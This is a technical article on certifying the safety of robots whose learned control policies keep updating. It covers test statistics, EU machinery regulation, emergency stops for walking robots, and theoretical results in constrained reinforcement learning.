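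A verified safety filter's guarantee holds whatever action the policy outputs, so it still holds after any update that leaves the filter unchanged. But it covers only the hazards in the filter's rules. The H1's filter had no rule about balance, so engineers would have to test for falls again after each update.

Otherwise, engineers have to repeat the tests. If a single robot learned a new policy every week, 30,000 ten-second runs would take half its time. Repeated testing also gives bad policies more chances to pass. A policy that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If 20 successive updates all produce such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

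### What a test report should contain

A report should identify the exact version of the policy. It should also give the number of runs and failures, so that readers can calculate the confidence limits themselves. Several earlier experiments show what else a report needs.

| What to report | What a reader could otherwise miss |
|---|---|
| Violations during training, including earlier data collection | Dyna-SAuR's failure count for the two-legged robot left out 4 million unprotected steps |
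| The worst runs | CPO's average cost on one navigation task was 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 |
| Results for each random seed | PPO-EAL clearly met its walking limits with only one seed in five |
| Conditions outside training | SafeVLA's cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to as much as 3.2 when lighting, colours or materials changed |
| How often the filter intervened | One navigation policy succeeded in 98.8% of runs with its filter and 38.7% without it |
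| Task performance | SafeVLA kept its cost low on nearly impossible tasks partly by standing still |

The number of filter interventions can also make testing much cheaper. A robot with a filter fails only if the policy needs correcting and the filter then fails to correct it:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \Pr(\text{filter needed}) \times \Pr(\text{filter fails when needed})$$

If the policy completes 300 runs without needing the filter, and the filter handles 300 staged emergencies, then the chance that a run needs the filter and the chance that the filter fails in an emergency are each below about 1%. The chance of both happening in a run is their product, which is below about 1 in 10,000 with at least 90% confidence. Showing this takes 600 tests instead of 30,000. But the staged emergencies have to resemble the ones the policy actually causes. Updating the policy can change those emergencies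 too, so engineers should keep counting interventions after the robot starts work.

### How European law treats machines that keep learning

In the European Union, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), known as Regulation 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, a 2006 directive remains in force. The regulation was originally due to apply six days earlier, but a correction changed the date, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

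The Regulation allows machines to learn, but it requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Even during the learning phase, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. A manufacturer can meet these requirements more easily with a fixed filter around a changing policy than with test results that become invalid each time the policy is updated.

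If the learning system itself performs a safety function, such as detecting people and braking, an independent body must assess it. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland, confirms that manufacturers can't avoid this by following a standard and assessing the system themselves. A learned filter would need independent assessment if it counts as self-evolving, but a conventional filter would not need it on these grounds, even if the policy it checks keeps learning.

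Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale must also assess it again. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as extra measures to keep the machine stable. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe a robot's future learning, and their original risk assessment must cover the hazards they can foresee from it. The Regulation exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably covers many of the robots in published learning experiments.

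The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because the network's behaviour came from learning. The Regulation's introduction excludes software that is incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition, but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour directly. Intertek's reading is plausible but has no legal force.

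The rules specific to AI are still incomplete. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains, a law that took effect in July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the machinery rules. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write those requirements. Manufacturers can meanwhile use standards developed for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that such standards cannot create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

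They give the example of a forklift whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to recognise a person, leaving no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring that learning machines be able to record data on their software's safety decisions, and that the data be kept for a year. But the records are only for showing national authorities that the machine complies, so the driver might never see them.

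### Why stopping can make a walking robot fall

Stopping can make a walking robot fall, even though it is the safest response for most machines. A wheeled robot can brake and cut power to its motors, but a walking robot that cuts power may collapse. If it locks its joints instead, its body keeps moving and can tip over the front foot.

Engineers often model a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height h and moves forward at speed v, the robot can come to rest only if its foot supports it at a distance of about

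$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.7 metres and a speed of 1 m/s, the distance is 27 centimetres. If the front foot isn't that far forward when someone presses the stop button, the robot has to take another step. It needs power, working sensors and a controller for that step, although one of these may be the reason for the emergency.

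Under European law, an emergency stop must end the danger "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements, so a humanoid could kneel or sit down before its motors switch off. But the law also requires that a power failure create no hazard, so a humanoid might need a reserve battery to lower itself, or a clear area to fall into. If a neural network controls the descent, it arguably performs a safety function and may need an independent assessment.

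No finished international standard covers these robots yet. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It is a committee draft, and national members are still commenting on it. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a second part will cover how companies install and use the robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that a review of five planned ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots found that none had been published.

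IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* reports that ISO published both parts of ISO 10218, the standard for conventional industrial robots, in February 2025. The first part covers the robots and the second covers their installation. ISO's scope statement for the first part excludes places open to the public and robots made before the standard was published. A separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, is under revision, and ISO lists the new version as a final draft awaiting approval.

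China has moved faster on humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on 1 April 2027. The *Beijing Daily* article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and require robots to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90% of the time. Making 29 successful grasps in a row is enough to show with 95% confidence that a robot's success rate exceeds 90%. Such a test measures basic competence but is too short to detect rare dangerous failures.

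### Should engineers freeze a policy before certification?

Freezing a learned policy helps show that a robot is safe because the robot then uses the same policy that was tested. Every robot of the same model can run the same version, so engineers can pool data from the robots, and investigators can reproduce a decision after an accident. Intertek warns that systems that keep learning can drift or forget earlier skills and need continuing validation. However, if Intertek's reading of the law is right, a learned safety component needs an independent assessment even when it is frozen.

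Developers of adaptive robots can point out that freezing a policy prevents it from improving with further training. The air hockey arm, for example, scored far more often after further training on the real table. A frozen policy can also become less safe, for instance when the robot's brakes wear down, so a frozen robot needs inspections and repeat tests too.

Some policies can adapt with frozen weights, for example by estimating brake strength from recent motion. Engineers can test this adaptation before certification by varying brake strength during test runs. The results remain valid as long as the changes the robot meets in use resemble those in the tests, whereas further training could produce an untested policy.

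Developers can also freeze only the safety system. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes a humanoid that combines AI with independent safety-critical controls. Its developer, Daniele Pucci, distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. Engineers could then update the AI without reassessing the evidence for the safety controls, provided those controls can handle whatever the updated AI does.

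The policy can still improve through tested releases. Robots collect data at work, engineers train a new version elsewhere, and the fleet receives it after it passes the tests. A hundred robots can complete 30,000 ten-second runs in 50 minutes, which makes frequent testing practical. But a release trained for the whole fleet may not suit one robot with worn brakes. That robot has to measure its stopping distance and slow down, or stay out of service until someone repairs it.

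## Which guarantees is the theory still missing?

Testing takes a lot of work because each result covers one policy in one set of conditions. A theorem can cover every policy that a training method might produce, as long as its assumptions hold. Theorists have proved many such theorems for safe reinforcement learning, but the assumptions rarely fit a robot, and some theorems describe an average of many policies, while a robot runs only one.

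### The policy the robot runs

Engineers install a single policy after training, and they would like a theorem guaranteeing that it keeps its average cost within the budget and earns close to the best reward possible within that budget. Most proofs for Lagrangian methods instead cover the average over all the policies produced during training.

The warehouse example illustrates the difference. The fast route earns 10 and always involves a close pass, the slow route earns 6 and involves none, and the budget is 0.3 close passes per trip. Suppose training alternates between two policies. The first takes the fast route on 60% of trips, so it earns 8.4 and makes 0.6 close passes per trip on average. The second always takes the slow route, so it earns 6 and makes none. Averaged over the two policies, the reward is 7.2 with 0.3 close passes per trip, the same as for the best permitted policy, but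 half of the policies use twice the budget.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, compare two ways of adding up violations over K rounds:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)$$

Here J_c(π_k) is the expected cost of the policy in round k, and d is the budget. Over 1,000 rounds of the alternating policies, the first sum is 0 and the second is 150. As Müller and colleagues point out, driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for hitting a wall in the one before.

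The average would accurately describe a robot that stored all the policies and drew one at random before each trip. But storing them takes a lot of memory, and if engineers draw once and install the result, they have an even chance of getting the policy that exceeds the budget. A single policy with the same average reward and cost does exist. In this example, it takes the fast route on 30% of trips. Constructing such a policy in general requires data on how often each stored policy visits every state, which a program can't tabulate for a robot with continuous joint angles.

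Recent proofs therefore concern the "last iterate", the policy that training ends with. Many of them rely on regularisation, which adds small terms that stop the policy and the multiplier from circling each other. One term rewards the policy for acting randomly. At a price of exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes used to score the same, but with this bonus each price has exactly one best mixture. The other term shrinks the multiplier λ slightly at each update. In the earlier equations for the share p of fast trips, with learning rates a and b, this second term alone changes the motion to

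$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = -ab\,(p-0.3-4\tau) \;-\; b\tau\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

where τ is the strength of the term. The last part acts as friction, so the swings die out. But the share now settles at 0.3 + 4τ, which is 34% for τ = 0.01 and therefore over budget. Halving τ halves the excess, but the swings then take twice as long to fade. Engineers can lower the budget in advance to make up for the excess.

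An augmented Lagrangian avoids this shift. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) uses a version whose quadratic penalty also applies somewhat below the budget while the multiplier is positive. In the warehouse, with λ = 4 and a penalty strength of 10, a mixture scores 7.2 − 5(p − 0.3)², which has its only maximum at p = 30%. Under the version in PPO-EAL, the always-slow policy ties with the best one.

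Their proof for problems with a finite list of states requires that training can start in every state, which for a humanoid includes the middle of a fall. In October Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, returned to regularisation and dropped this requirement. Their method updates the policy once per change in the penalty weight, and starts from a policy already well trained for the first weight.

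The main theorems in both papers assume that the program can calculate each policy's expected reward and cost exactly. A robot has to explore and estimate them from its own runs. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, September 2026) covers that case. The table shows how much more work each bound requires for an error ten times smaller. The work is measured in either gradient evaluations, which are calculations, or episodes, which are runs, so the two can't be compared directly.

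| Work | What it adds to training | Problems covered | Extra work for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Regularisation | Finite states and actions, unknown dynamics | 10¹⁴ times the episodes |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | Quadratic penalty | Finite states, or log-linear policies; exact values | 10⁶ times the gradient evaluations |
| Tran and colleagues | Regularisation | Linear and some more general models, finite actions, unknown dynamics | 10⁶ times the episodes |
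| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | Regularisation and a trained starting policy | Finite states, or log-linear policies; exact values | About 3,200 times the gradient evaluations |

A log-linear policy scores each action by a weighted sum of fixed features, much like a neural network in which only the last layer can change. The figure of 10⁶ for Tran and colleagues applies when the policy class can represent every update exactly. Otherwise an error remains that no amount of data removes. Leaving out constants, it is

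$$\frac{H^{5/3}}{\xi^{1/3}}\;\epsilon_{\text{act}}^{1/3}$$

where H is the number of steps in a run, ξ is the slack and ε_act measures how badly the policy class fits an update in the worst state. With 500 steps and a slack of 1, keeping the remaining error below 5 would require ε_act to be about 4 × 10⁻¹². Neural networks come with no such figure.

Tran and colleagues leave continuous actions and neural networks to future work, and most robots use both. Lu and colleagues tested their May method with neural networks on simulated robots, where it performed about as well as CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, but their theorems don't cover those tests.

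### How much data zero violation takes

A useful theorem would also tell engineers how many runs a robot needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an answer for problems with S states, A actions and runs of H steps, in which each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1. If the final reward may fall short by ε and the cost may exceed the budget by ε, the number of runs is about

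$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. If the cost may not exceed the budget at all, it rises to

$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\,\zeta^2}$$

where ζ is the slack. Zero violation therefore takes (H/ζ)² times as many runs.

For a warehouse floor divided into 100 cells, with five possible moves, runs of 50 steps and ε set to 1, the formula gives 62.5 million runs if a small violation is allowed. If no violation is allowed, it gives about 6 billion runs with a slack of 5 and 156 billion with a slack of 1.

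Slack matters because the program never knows the true cost exactly. To be sure of meeting the budget, it aims for a lower one, d − Δ, where the margin Δ covers the error in its estimates. The best policy for the original budget may break the lower one. Mixing in the safest policy on a share Δ/ζ of runs brings the cost down by enough, but each of those runs can lose up to H in reward. To keep the total loss below ε/2, the margin can be at most

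$$\Delta = \frac{\zeta\,\varepsilon}{2H}$$

In the warehouse with a slack of 5, Δ is 0.05, so the program has to estimate the cost to within 0.05 instead of 1. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, and replacing ε with Δ in the first formula gives the second, apart from a constant.

Both formulas match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better on every problem of this kind. The first is also the lower bound for learning with no safety limit, so if small violations are acceptable, adding a safety limit barely increases the data needed in the worst case.

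The zero-violation result has the same weakness as the alternating policies. Liu and colleagues' algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it used, so a single policy drawn from the mixture can exceed the budget. The algorithm also requires knowing the slack in advance, and the policies it runs while learning may be unsafe.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its algorithm first uses a fixed number of episodes, which may be unsafe, to find a safe policy and estimate its cost. With high probability, every later policy is safe, so the total violation stops growing. The algorithm then averages numerical descriptions of its safe policies. Descriptions of safe policies form a convex set, so the single policy built from the average is also safe. On a real robot, the first phase would still need a simulator or a trusted backup controller.

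The number of states is the larger obstacle. If engineers divide the angle and speed of each of 12 joints into ten intervals, the robot has 10²⁴ states. Tran and colleagues' bounds use a measure of the model's complexity instead of the number of states, but they grow faster as the slack shrinks. If the policy class fits exactly, halving the slack multiplies their bound by 64, while it multiplies Liu and colleagues' bound by four. No result in this group gives a practical number of runs for a neural network that controls a walking robot.

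### Budgets that every run must meet

Even with a perfect model and unlimited data, a program may be unable to calculate the best policy in a reasonable time. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study budgets that the running total may never exceed, at any moment of any possible run. A battery is an example, because a robot can't drive on energy it will save tomorrow. (This meaning of "anytime" has nothing to do with stopping training early.)

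Suppose a robot with 5 units of energy per trip can choose from three parcels that earn 6, 10 and 12 and take 1, 2 and 3 units to deliver. If the battery only had to last on average, the robot could deliver the first two on every trip and the third on two thirds of trips. It would use 5 units and earn 24 on average, but the battery would run out whenever it took all three. If the battery must last every time, the best choice is the second and third parcels, which earn 22. Picking parcels by reward per unit of energy earns only 16.

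This is the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem. Three parcels allow only eight combinations, but 50 allow about 10¹⁵. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under such a budget is NP-complete even with one state and two actions, here "take" and "leave". No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Average budgets are much easier to handle, because the best policy can choose actions at random and linear programming can find it.

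Under a hard budget, a small change in the budget can also make the best reward jump. If the battery shrinks from 5 units to 4.9, the best reward falls from 22 to 18 under the hard budget, but only from 24 to 23.6 under the average budget. A Lagrange multiplier measures how steeply the reward rises with the budget, so it is little use where the reward changes in jumps. Training with a smaller average budget doesn't solve the problem either, because McMahan and Zhu show that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from the best.

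With two hard budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that stays within both, even one that performs poorly. For example, a robot might have two cargo bays that each hold 6 kilograms and need to load parcels of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 kilograms. If it puts each parcel in the emptier bay, both bays reach 5 kilograms and the last parcel doesn't fit. The only arrangement that works puts the two 3-kilogram parcels together. Finding such a split for a long list of parcels is another standard NP-hard problem.

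Some cases are manageable. If the budget counts events, such as three close passes per shift, the robot's remaining allowance has only four possible values, which hardly enlarges the problem. For a single budget that actions use up in finely varying amounts, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes as close to the best reward as the designer likes and never exceeds the budget. It saves time by rounding the rewards but keeps the amounts charged to the budget exact. The method cannot handle several such budgets at once or a limit on the probability of failure, and McMahan cites proofs that those problems are hard even to approximate.

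A limit that applies to each step separately, such as keeping half a metre away from people, does not involve this packing problem. However, exact reachability analysis for such a limit is impractical for robots with many joints because they have too many states.

A legged robot may have limits on battery charge, motor heat and total impact, all of which must hold in every run. The hardness results rule out a fast method that works for all such problems, but they describe the worst case. Real robots may have some structure that makes their problems easier, and a useful theorem would identify that structure.

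### A world that changes without notice

Engineers would also like a guarantee that a robot stays within its limits while its body or surroundings change. No method can provide this for arbitrary changes. Suppose the robot is driving toward the wall at the highest speed from which it can still stop, and its brakes suddenly weaken. Its earlier data gave it no reason to drive more slowly, so it hits the wall. If engineers could assume a minimum braking strength, the robot could choose a safe speed, but the guarantee would no longer cover changes that weaken the brakes below that minimum.

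The problem remains even when constraints only have to hold on average. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) showed that a learner can't always match the highest reward that someone who knew all future conditions could earn within the constraints.

An example with 2,000 warehouse trips shows why. The budget is an average of 0.5 close passes per trip. During the first 1,000 trips, each fast trip involves one close pass and earns 4 more than a slow one. After that, one of two things happens:

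- **The aisle empties.** Fast trips still earn 4 more but involve no close passes. With hindsight, the robot should have taken the fast route every time.
- **The aisle stays busy and parcels become urgent.** Fast trips still involve a close pass but now earn 20 more. With hindsight, the robot should have saved at least half of its budget for the second half.

The robot has to decide how to drive during the first 1,000 trips without knowing which case will happen. If it always stays within the total budget, its best compromise is to take the fast route on 60% of those trips. It then falls 1,600 short of the best fixed mixture in either case. If both halves are twice as long, the shortfall doubles, so the average shortfall per trip never shrinks.

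Theorists get around this impossibility by restricting what can change. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, let the rewards change arbitrarily but assume the costs always come from the same distribution. The average shortfall and violation per episode then shrink towards zero, although halving their bounds takes 16 times as many episodes. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the same distinction. These results suit a robot that keeps receiving new tasks, but not one whose brakes wear down.

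Other results allow the dangers to change but limit the total change with a variation budget, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the sum of all changes in rewards and dynamics from one episode to the next. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2022) assumes that the algorithm is given this total in advance. The algorithm must also be given either the amount the constraints change within each stretch of training or a minimum slack that every episode has. It restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that old data don't distort them.

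For problems with finite states and a known minimum slack, the bound on the total violation over M episodes grows as M^(2/3)B^(1/3), where B is the total change. If the brakes eventually stop wearing, B stops growing and the bound on the average violation per episode shrinks as M increases. If they wear at a steady rate v, then B = vM and the bound on the total grows as v^(1/3)M. The bound on the average is then proportional to v^(1/3), so halving it requires wear that is eight times slower.

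This kind of bound lets a safe episode offset an unsafe one. Ding and Lavaei defend this with examples such as energy supply, where a surplus can balance a shortage, but safe episodes don't undo a robot's crash. A variation budget also treats losing half the braking power suddenly the same as losing it gradually over 10,000 stops, although only the gradual loss gives the robot a warning. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) separates total drift, changes in the drift's speed and abrupt switches, but for learning without safety constraints.

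*Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) counts violations without letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones, and its algorithm doesn't need to know how much the constraints change. But the paper studies repeated choices among a few actions, with no robot dynamics. When the learner sees only the results of the action it took, as a robot does, total violation over T rounds is bounded by about √T + C and lost reward by about √T + C√T, where C measures how far the constraints stray from a fixed reference. With 10,000 rounds and C = 50, the violation bound is 150, but the bound on lost reward is 5,100, about half of the most the learner could lose.

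If engineers can't limit the amount of change at all, they can still keep the average violation small by giving up most of the reward. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) guarantees a fraction ρ/(ρ + H) of the best reward, up to a constant, where ρ is the slack and H is the number of steps in a run. With 50 steps and a slack of 5, the fraction is about 9%.

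### Why guarantees for separate parts don't simply add up

A working robot may combine a policy, a learned safety filter and a neural network that estimates positions from camera images. Engineers would like to prove each part safe separately and add up the remaining risks. If the filter tolerates position errors up to some margin, the following inequality does hold:

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{some error exceeds the margin}) + \Pr(\text{filter fails although no error does})$$

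The difficulty is finding the two numbers on the right. If the camera network's error exceeds the margin on 0.1% of images, and these errors are independent, a 500-step run has a 39% chance of at least one such error.

The 0.1% also comes from a particular set of test images, while the policy and the filter determine which images the robot sees. Suppose the robot at the wall has 0.5 metres of clearance and its policy always proposes 1.67 m/s. If the camera reads the distance correctly, the filter cuts the speed to 1.41 m/s, but if the camera reads 0.7 metres, the filter allows 1.67 m/s and the robot overshoots its limit by 20 centimetres. So whenever the filter allows the proposed speed at this distance, the reading is wrong, however accurate the camera is on average.

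Training can make this worse. If faster driving earns more reward, the policy may learn to approach the wall from angles where the camera overestimates the distance. It can exploit a learned filter's mistakes in the same way. So an error rate measured with one policy may not hold for the next.

Assumptions can also be circular. The camera may be accurate only when the robot moves below a certain speed, because fast motion blurs its images. The filter keeps the robot below that speed only if the camera is accurate. A single bad reading can then break both guarantees.

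Theorists can combine errors within one algorithm. Tran and colleagues, for example, add the errors from estimating values, fitting the policy and adjusting the multiplier. Their proof depends on bounding the estimation errors in all rounds of training at once and the fitting error in every state. A camera network, however, usually comes with an average error over test images, and nobody can list all the images it might receive.

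Engineers can allow for a known maximum error by subtracting it from each reading. With a 20-centimetre margin, the robot at the wall may drive at only 1.1 m/s when the camera reads 0.5 metres, about a fifth slower than with perfect readings. The safety guarantee then depends on the error never exceeding 20 centimetres. For a learned estimator, engineers have usually tested this limit but not proved it.

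### What would a bound on adaptability measure?

All these results bound reward or violations, but none directly measures how well a robot adapts. The closest standard quantity is dynamic regret, which adds up the difference between the robot's reward in each episode and the best possible reward under that episode's conditions.

Suppose a mechanic fits the robot at the wall with better brakes, so the safe speed at 0.5 metres rises from 1.41 to 1.73 m/s. One robot tries higher speeds at once and reaches the new limit after ten runs, but crosses the safety line twice. A second robot takes 400 runs to reach the limit and never crosses the line. A third keeps driving at 1.41 m/s forever. The first robot ranks highest on dynamic regret, while a safety guarantee doesn't distinguish the second from the third.

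A better measure would fix the permitted probability of a violation and count the runs a robot needs after a change to come within ε of the best policy it can reach safely. Some good policies can't be reached safely because the robot would have to try dangerous ones first, as in the proof for ActSafe. The count should cover the worst change in a stated class, since any robot can adapt to a small enough change. The drifting-MDP work makes a related distinction between dynamic regret caused by the environment's movement and dynamic regret caused by the algorithm's errors.

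Theorists could then compare the smallest possible count with and without the safety limit, and the difference would measure how much the limit reduces adaptability. In the brake example, a robot with no limit could measure its new brakes in one stop from high speed. If each safe stop justifies driving at most 5% faster, a robot with the limit needs five stops, four more than the robot without it.

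Ni and Kamgarpour's result for safe meta-learning comes closest to such a theorem, because it covers the amount of practice as well as the cost. But it doesn't apply if the robot's body changes in a way that its designers left out of the family of tasks.
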